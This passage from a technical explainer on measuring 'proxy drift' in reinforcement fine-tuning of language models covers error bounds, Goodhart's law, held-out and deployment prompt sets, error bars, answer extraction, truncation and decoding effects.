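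The true value uses the correct reward, the exact penalty and the whole distribution of prompts. With probability at least 1 − δ, the measured score differs from it by at most the sum of three terms:

- sampling error: (1 + 2βτ) · (√(ln(4/δ) / 2n) + √(ln(4/δ) / 2nK))
- reward shift: C · √L
- KL clipping: β times the average amount that clipping removes from ℓ

Sampling error has one part from the choice of prompts and another from the responses sampled for each prompt. Without a KL penalty, and with 500 prompts and eight responses per prompt, the prompt part is 6.6 percentage points and the response part is 2.3, both at 95% confidence. Sampling more responses per prompt would reduce only the response part. The developer would need four times as many prompts to halve the prompt part.

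In the reward-shift term, L is the reward model's mean squared error on data like its training data. The factor C is at least 1 and grows as the prompts or the policy's responses become less like that data. If the reward model's typical error is 0.1, this term is 10 points when C is 1 and 30 points when C is 3. More test prompts reduce neither this term nor the clipping term, which arises because clipping changes the penalty itself.

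The bound limits the size of the error but not its direction, whereas a claim of drift is about whether reward went down. The bound also applies to one policy at a time and is too loose to detect small changes between two. In the pass@8 run that Barakat and colleagues measured, it would allow an error of about 8 points at each checkpoint, more than three times the fall in pass@1. A paired comparison on the same prompts is much more sensitive.

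Tang and colleagues also assume that the test prompts are independent draws from the distribution the model will face in use. Training sets often break this assumption, because developers leave out whole subjects or choose prompts by difficulty. A model can score high on such a set while its scores fall on other prompts, and the sampling term doesn't cover that drop. The bound also has no term for conflicting gradients, so it can't predict which prompts will have lower scores.

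The basic version of the bound requires the developer to fix the policy before seeing the test prompts. A second version lets the developer choose the policy afterwards, but its sampling error is larger. If the developer chooses among 20 checkpoints, the prompt part in the example grows from 6.6 points to about 9.

### Whether proxy drift is a case of Goodhart's law

There is a good case for calling proxy drift an instance of Goodhart's law, since developers optimise a measure in place of what they want. Gao and colleagues say that overfitting can be seen as a special case of the law, in which the proxy is the score on a finite set of samples and the goal includes performance beyond them. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, call the law weak when further optimisation of the measure is useless for the goal, and strong when it is harmful.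 By these definitions, a plateau in the full objective would be weak Goodhart and overall drift would be strong Goodhart.

One objection to using the name "Goodhart's law" here is that people who hear it usually look for a flaw in the measure and try to build a better reward. A better reward can't help if the checker is already perfect and the harm comes from the prompts or their weights. The name would also become very broad, because it would cover almost every difference between a training score and a test score.

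Goodhart's law also describes a relationship between proxy and goal that holds until optimisation breaks it, but proxy drift can occur even when the two conflict from the start. In the three-prompt example, training on prompt C alone lowers average accuracy from the first step, however small that step is.

The pass@8 run looks more like Goodhart's law, because the pass@1 and pass@8 gradients came to point in opposing directions only during training. But the gradients were barely aligned at the start, and there was no measured rise in pass@1 before it fell.

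The name "Goodhart's law" fits runs in which the sampled and full objectives improve together before drift appears, as can happen with a random subset of prompts. When the weights or the choice of prompts put the two objectives in conflict from the first step, "negative interference" is more accurate, and it draws attention to the prompts instead of the reward.

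## How to measure the loss on other prompts

The reward curve in a training log is a poor guide to proxy drift because it covers only the prompts used at each training step. Those prompts change from step to step, so changes in the curve partly reflect differences between prompts. To detect drift, developers need to score the same prompts with the same reward at two or more checkpoints.

### Four sets of prompts

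Before training, the developer should fix the reward, including the code that extracts the final answer, and the decoding settings, such as the sampling temperature and the maximum response length. Each checkpoint then answers every prompt in four sets several times:

- Recent prompts come from the last few training batches.
- Rested prompts belong to the training set, but the run hasn't sampled them for some time.
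- Held-out prompts come from the same source as the training set, but training never uses them.
- Deployment prompts come from the population that the model will serve.

The recent prompts change as training goes on, so the developer also has to score the earlier checkpoint on the prompts that are recent at the later checkpoint. This is easy if the program saves its checkpoints and the order of its prompts. The developer should choose the rested prompts at random. If the program rests prompts because the model got them all right, their scores will drop even if the model stays the same, because some of those successes were luck.

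| Recent | Rested | Held-out | Deployment | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up | Up | Up | Up | No drift in the averages |
| Up | Down | Up | Up | Loss of answers memorised earlier in training |
| Up | Up | Down | Down | Memorisation of the training set, with drift elsewhere |
| Up | Up | Up | Down | Drift on kinds of prompt that the training source lacks |
| Up | Down | Down | Down | Broad interference from recent updates |
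| Down | Down | Down | Down | Unstable training or a measurement error |

In the first column, "up" means that the sampled objective, weighted as the algorithm weights it, has risen. For GRPO, this objective is roughly the average arcsine of √p, which can rise while plain accuracy falls. If the sampled objective has fallen, the failure isn't proxy drift.

Standard benchmarks are an imperfect substitute for deployment prompts. *CapTrack* (2026) measured what models forgot after further training, including training for law and medicine, and found the largest losses in robustness and default behaviour. Tests of general knowledge did not fully measure these losses.

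### Estimating the objective under other weights

Once the developer has estimated each prompt's success rate at both checkpoints, they can estimate the change in accuracy for a different mix of prompts without sampling again. They give each prompt a weight v, equal to its type's share of the new mix divided by that type's share of the test set. The estimated change in accuracy is the average of the prompts' changes in success rate, weighted by v.

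In the earlier example, accuracy rose by 20 points on algebra and fell by 20 on geometry. On a test set of 400 algebra and 100 geometry problems, the average rises by 12 points. If users send 40% algebra and 60% geometry, weighting the test set to match gives each algebra problem a weight of 0.5 and each geometry problem a weight of 3, and the average falls by 4 points.

Uneven weights make the estimate less precise. The effective number of prompts is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares, which is 250 here instead of 500. This widens the confidence interval by about 40%. Weighting can't make up for a type of prompt that the test set lacks, so deployment prompts need their own test set.

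Pass@k needs a different formula because it is not linear in p. If c of n responses are correct, an unbiased estimate is 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k responses from n. With 4 correct responses out of 32, this gives a pass@8 of 70%. Substituting the observed rate of 12.5% for p in 1 − (1 − p)⁸ gives 66%, and this method underestimates pass@8 on average.

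Weighting prompts by difficulty can also create false changes in the score. Suppose the model solves every prompt half the time at both checkpoints, and the developer weights each prompt by its failure rate in four responses from the earlier checkpoint. If the developer also uses those responses to score the earlier checkpoint, it averages 37.5%, because prompts that failed more often by chance get more weight. Independent responses from the later checkpoint average 50%, a false gain of 12.5 points. Setting the weights with responses that aren't used for scoring removes this error.

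### How precise the averages are

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for comparing two models on the same questions. Applied to two checkpoints, it is

variance of the mean change = (ω² + σ²/K + σ²/K) / n

Here n is the number of prompts, and K is the number of independent responses per prompt from each checkpoint. The spread ω is the standard deviation of the true changes across prompts. The variance of a single response's reward is σ². For rewards of 0 and 1, σ² is largest when p is 0.5, where it equals 0.25.

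With 500 prompts, 32 responses, a spread of 0.20 and σ² at its maximum, the variance is (0.04 + 0.0078 + 0.0078)/500. The standard error is the square root of this, 1.05 percentage points, so the 95% interval is about ±2.1 points. The table shows how the interval depends on the number of prompts and responses.

| Prompts | Responses per prompt | 95% interval, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1 | ±6.4 |
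| 500 | 8 | ±2.8 |
| 500 | 32 | ±2.1 |
| 500 | Unlimited | ±1.8 |
| 2,000 | 8 | ±1.4 |

Sampling eight responses to each of 2,000 prompts takes about as much compute as sampling 32 to each of 500, but gives a narrower confidence interval for the average. More responses per prompt are useful mainly for studying individual prompts or pass@k.

A test with an interval of ±2.1 points won't reliably detect a fall of 2.1 points. By Miller's power formula, the true fall would have to be about 3 points for the test to detect it 80% of the time. A non-significant result also isn't evidence of no drift. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) fixes in advance how small a change must be to count as no change. If that limit is 1 point, the whole interval must lie between −1 and +1, so an interval of ±2.1 is too wide to show no drift.

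The right interval also depends on the claim. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates the noise in a model's answers from the noise in the choice of questions. For a claim about only these 500 prompts, the ω² term drops out and the interval shrinks to ±1.1 points. A claim about similar prompts in general requires the full formula. Wang points out that an accuracy curve over training shows only the noise in the answers, because every checkpoint is tested on the same questions.

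In the pass@8 experiment, Barakat and colleagues based their interval of ±0.49 points on variation among five training runs. All five used the same 500 test problems, so the interval leaves out the noise from choosing those problems. If the true changes had a spread of 0.20 across problems, this noise alone would add about ±1.8 points. The fall of 2.40 points in pass@1 would still be significant for similar problems, but the rise of 1.65 points in pass@8 would not.

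A comparison of two checkpoints also describes only one training run. In *Is it RL or Data?*, three GRPO runs on the same easy prompts ended with test accuracies of 77.7%, 70.0% and 75.3%. Researchers need several runs, and another method to compare against, before they attribute drift to a particular method.

Related prompts give less information than independent ones. Miller found that accounting for this tripled the standard errors on DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage. The same correction applies to test sets that contain several versions of one problem.

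Testing many checkpoints increases the risk of a false alarm. Comparing four later checkpoints with the first on all four sets takes 16 tests. If these were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm at the 5% level would be 56%. The developer can name one main comparison in advance or test all the checkpoints together, as *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) does for several models.

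A single checkpoint can also be unusually good or bad. *Signal and Noise* (2025) proposes measuring this variation over the last few checkpoints of a run. Averaging neighbouring checkpoints reduces the variation. In Wang's comparison of two training runs on 500 programming tasks, averaging raised the difference between the runs from 1.7 to 3.5 standard errors.

### Prompts that only seem to get worse

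A rise in the average can hide losses on some prompts, but a count of the prompts whose scores fell will include some that fell by chance. Suppose the model's success probability stays at 50% on every prompt, and we sample four responses per prompt from each of two checkpoints. On average, the two scores will tie on 27% of prompts (70/256), and the rest will split evenly between apparent gains and losses, so about 36% of prompts will appear to get worse.

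Taking more responses makes this count even more misleading. With one response per checkpoint, 25% of the unchanged prompts go from right to wrong. With 32, 45% appear to get worse because ties are rarer, though most of the drops are smaller.

*Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert et al., 2025) corrects for lucky guesses in multiple-choice tests. Its formula assumes that the questions a model guesses on before training are unrelated to those it gets wrong afterwards. Suppose an unchanged model is tested twice on four-option questions and scores 80% each time because it knows some answers and guesses the rest. If it guesses on the same questions both times, 5% of all questions go from right to wrong by chance, but the correction removes only 1.3 of those 5 percentage points. The correction also doesn't apply to open-ended problems.

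Sampling new responses solves the problem more generally. The developer uses one batch of responses from both checkpoints to select the prompts whose scores seem to have fallen, and a new batch from both to measure the change. In the example with four responses, the selected prompts appear to fall by 38 points on average in the first batch. In the new batch, the average change is zero, apart from random error. Both checkpoints need new responses, because if the developer retests only the later one, the earlier checkpoint's lucky scores remain and the selected prompts still appear to fall by 19 points.

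With two batches, the developer can also estimate the spread of the true changes without deciding which prompts got worse. For each prompt, the developer multiplies the change in one batch by the change in the other. Random errors in independent batches cancel on average, so the mean of these products estimates the mean squared true change. Subtracting the square of the true mean change leaves the variance of the true changes, ω². If average accuracy hasn't risen but ω² is clearly above zero, some prompts must have got worse.

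*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* also describes a null test, which compares two samples from the same model. If a developer finds drift between two batches of responses from one checkpoint, the measurement procedure is faulty.

### Changes that look like drift

Answer extraction can make a change in format look like a change in ability. In *Is it RL or Data?*, an early version of the extraction code accepted an answer only if it was on a line in an exact format, and rejected common variations such as bold type. It marked 3,326 correct answers wrong in a set of 49,600 responses. A more flexible rule, which the study adopted before training began, reduced the share of responses with no extractable answer from 37.1% to 0.9%. Under the old rule, a model that started to put its answers in bold would have scored lower even if it still solved the problems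 correctly.

Harmon and colleagues found a similar problem in models further trained on code. Such a model might answer a general question and then continue with code, which made the answer hard to extract. Including examples in the prompt reduced the problem.

Developers can check whether a fall in reward comes from the format of the answers by saving every response and scoring it again with a second rule. A more lenient rule can also be inaccurate. For example, if it accepts the correct number anywhere in a response, longer responses score higher because they contain more numbers. If the fall disappears under an accurate rule, the model can still solve the problems but no longer gives its answers in the format the reward requires. This is still proxy drift by the strict definition, because the reward fell, but the remedy is to fix the format.

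Truncation matters because reinforcement fine-tuning often makes responses longer. In *Is it RL or Data?*, responses were limited to 4,352 tokens, and any that reached the limit scored zero. On a set of harder problems, the base model scored 25.0% and hit the limit on 13.0% of them. After GRPO on prompts of mixed difficulty, the models averaged 30.8% but hit the limit on 47.5% of the problems.

To see how much truncation could matter, the study scored the truncated responses once as all wrong and once as all right. Doing the same with these figures puts the effect of GRPO anywhere from a loss of 7 points to a gain of 53. A higher length limit gives a better estimate. When the study doubled the limit, one set of GRPO models increased its lead over models trained by rejection sampling from 3.0 to 11.5 points on the harder problems, although the GRPO models still hit the limit on 11% to 31%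 of those problems.

Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, exclude truncated responses instead. This avoids counting unfinished answers as wrong, but it could hide losses on problems where the new model's responses have become too long. If the deployed model will have the same length limit, a truncated answer should count as a failure.

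The decoding method can reverse the direction of a result. *Is it RL or Data?* included a control run that rewarded any complete response with an explicit final answer, right or wrong. Accuracy rose from 42.5% to 60.3% with sampling at temperature 1 but fell from 67.3% to 63.7% with greedy decoding. This was only one run, but it shows why a developer shouldn't compare a greedy score from one checkpoint with a sampled score from another.

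Greedy decoding gives repeatable answers only under the same conditions. In the study, running the same model on different machines changed between 6% and 10% of its answers from right to wrong or the reverse. Accuracy shifted by up to 2.3 points on the main test and 5.0 points on the harder one.

Miller advises against lowering the temperature just to reduce noise, because this changes the quantity measured. Suppose a model's chances of answering true-or-false questions correctly are spread evenly between one-third and 1. Its average accuracy is 67% with ordinary sampling but 75% at temperature zero, where it always gives its more likely answer. For proxy drift, the main measurement should use the same sampling settings as training, because these define p(x). A developer who plans to deploy the model at temperature zero should also measure it at that setting.

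### Gradient agreement as an early warning

The agreement score estimates the effect of the next small step, so it can signal a loss before accuracy falls. It gave some warning in the pass@8 experiment. By step 125, the cosine between the pass@1 and pass@8 gradients was already clearly negative, but pass@1 had fallen only by about the reported error at each checkpoint, and most of its decline came later.

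The cosine was less useful for predicting how fast accuracy would fall. The measured conflict was slightly weaker at step 375 than at step 250, but pass@1 fell slightly faster after step 375. The cosine was slightly positive at the start, even though a small decline followed.

Checking the average conflict takes less memory than computing an agreement score for every prompt. E[w·a] is the inner product of two average gradients, one weighted as in training and one unweighted, so the program needs to store only those two. For a model with 8 billion parameters, each takes 16 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. The program also has to generate the sampled responses and compute their gradients. Barakat and colleagues reduced the computation by using only the final hidden layer or the LoRA parameters, but this misses any conflict in the other parameters.

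Using separate responses for each gradient removes the bias from shared sampling errors but leaves the estimates noisy. If none of the sampled responses to a prompt is correct, its estimated gradient is zero, even if training is about to make that prompt harder to solve.

An update can also conflict with a particular group of prompts even when the average is positive. To avoid lowering geometry accuracy, for example, the developer would need to compare the optimiser's actual update with the gradient of geometry accuracy.

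Signals that take less compute don't solve the problem either. Sheng and Lu compared old and new versions of language models and tried to predict which correct answers would become wrong. The model's confidence worked best on multiple-choice questions and simpler mathematics, while changes in response probabilities helped more often on harder mathematics and code. No signal worked best for every update. They judged each version by one greedy answer per prompt, so some apparent losses may have come from fragile answers that a tiny change could reverse.

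Gradient measurements are therefore most useful for deciding when to run a full accuracy test. They can't replace it.

### When a held-out set loses its value

A held-out set gives a fair test only if its results don't influence training. If a developer uses it to choose the learning rate, the prompt weights or the checkpoint to release, the chosen option will probably do better on those prompts than on similar ones.

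Treating the highest-scoring checkpoint as the peak can create false drift. Suppose ten checkpoints all have a true accuracy of 50% on each of 500 prompts, and each checkpoint gives one response per prompt. The highest score will be about 3.4 points too high on average, so later checkpoints will seem worse. With 32 responses per prompt, the error shrinks to about 0.6 points.

Testing the chosen checkpoint again with fresh responses removes this sampling error. But the checkpoint was chosen for its score on those prompts, so that score can still overstate its accuracy on others, and only testing on new prompts avoids this bias. The risk is greater if the developer keeps adjusting the training mix until the held-out score stops falling. Training is then partly optimised for the held-out set, and the score can recover while accuracy on other prompts keeps falling.

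*Is it RL or Data?* used separate problems for selection and final testing. For rejection sampling, it used 100 validation problems to choose among nine settings on each of three training sets. It also recorded its hypotheses before training and labelled the comparisons added after seeing the test results. A developer looking for drift can do the same with two held-out sets and two deployment sets, using one of each throughout training and keeping the others for a single final test. If that test leads to another round of training, the next final test needs new prompts.
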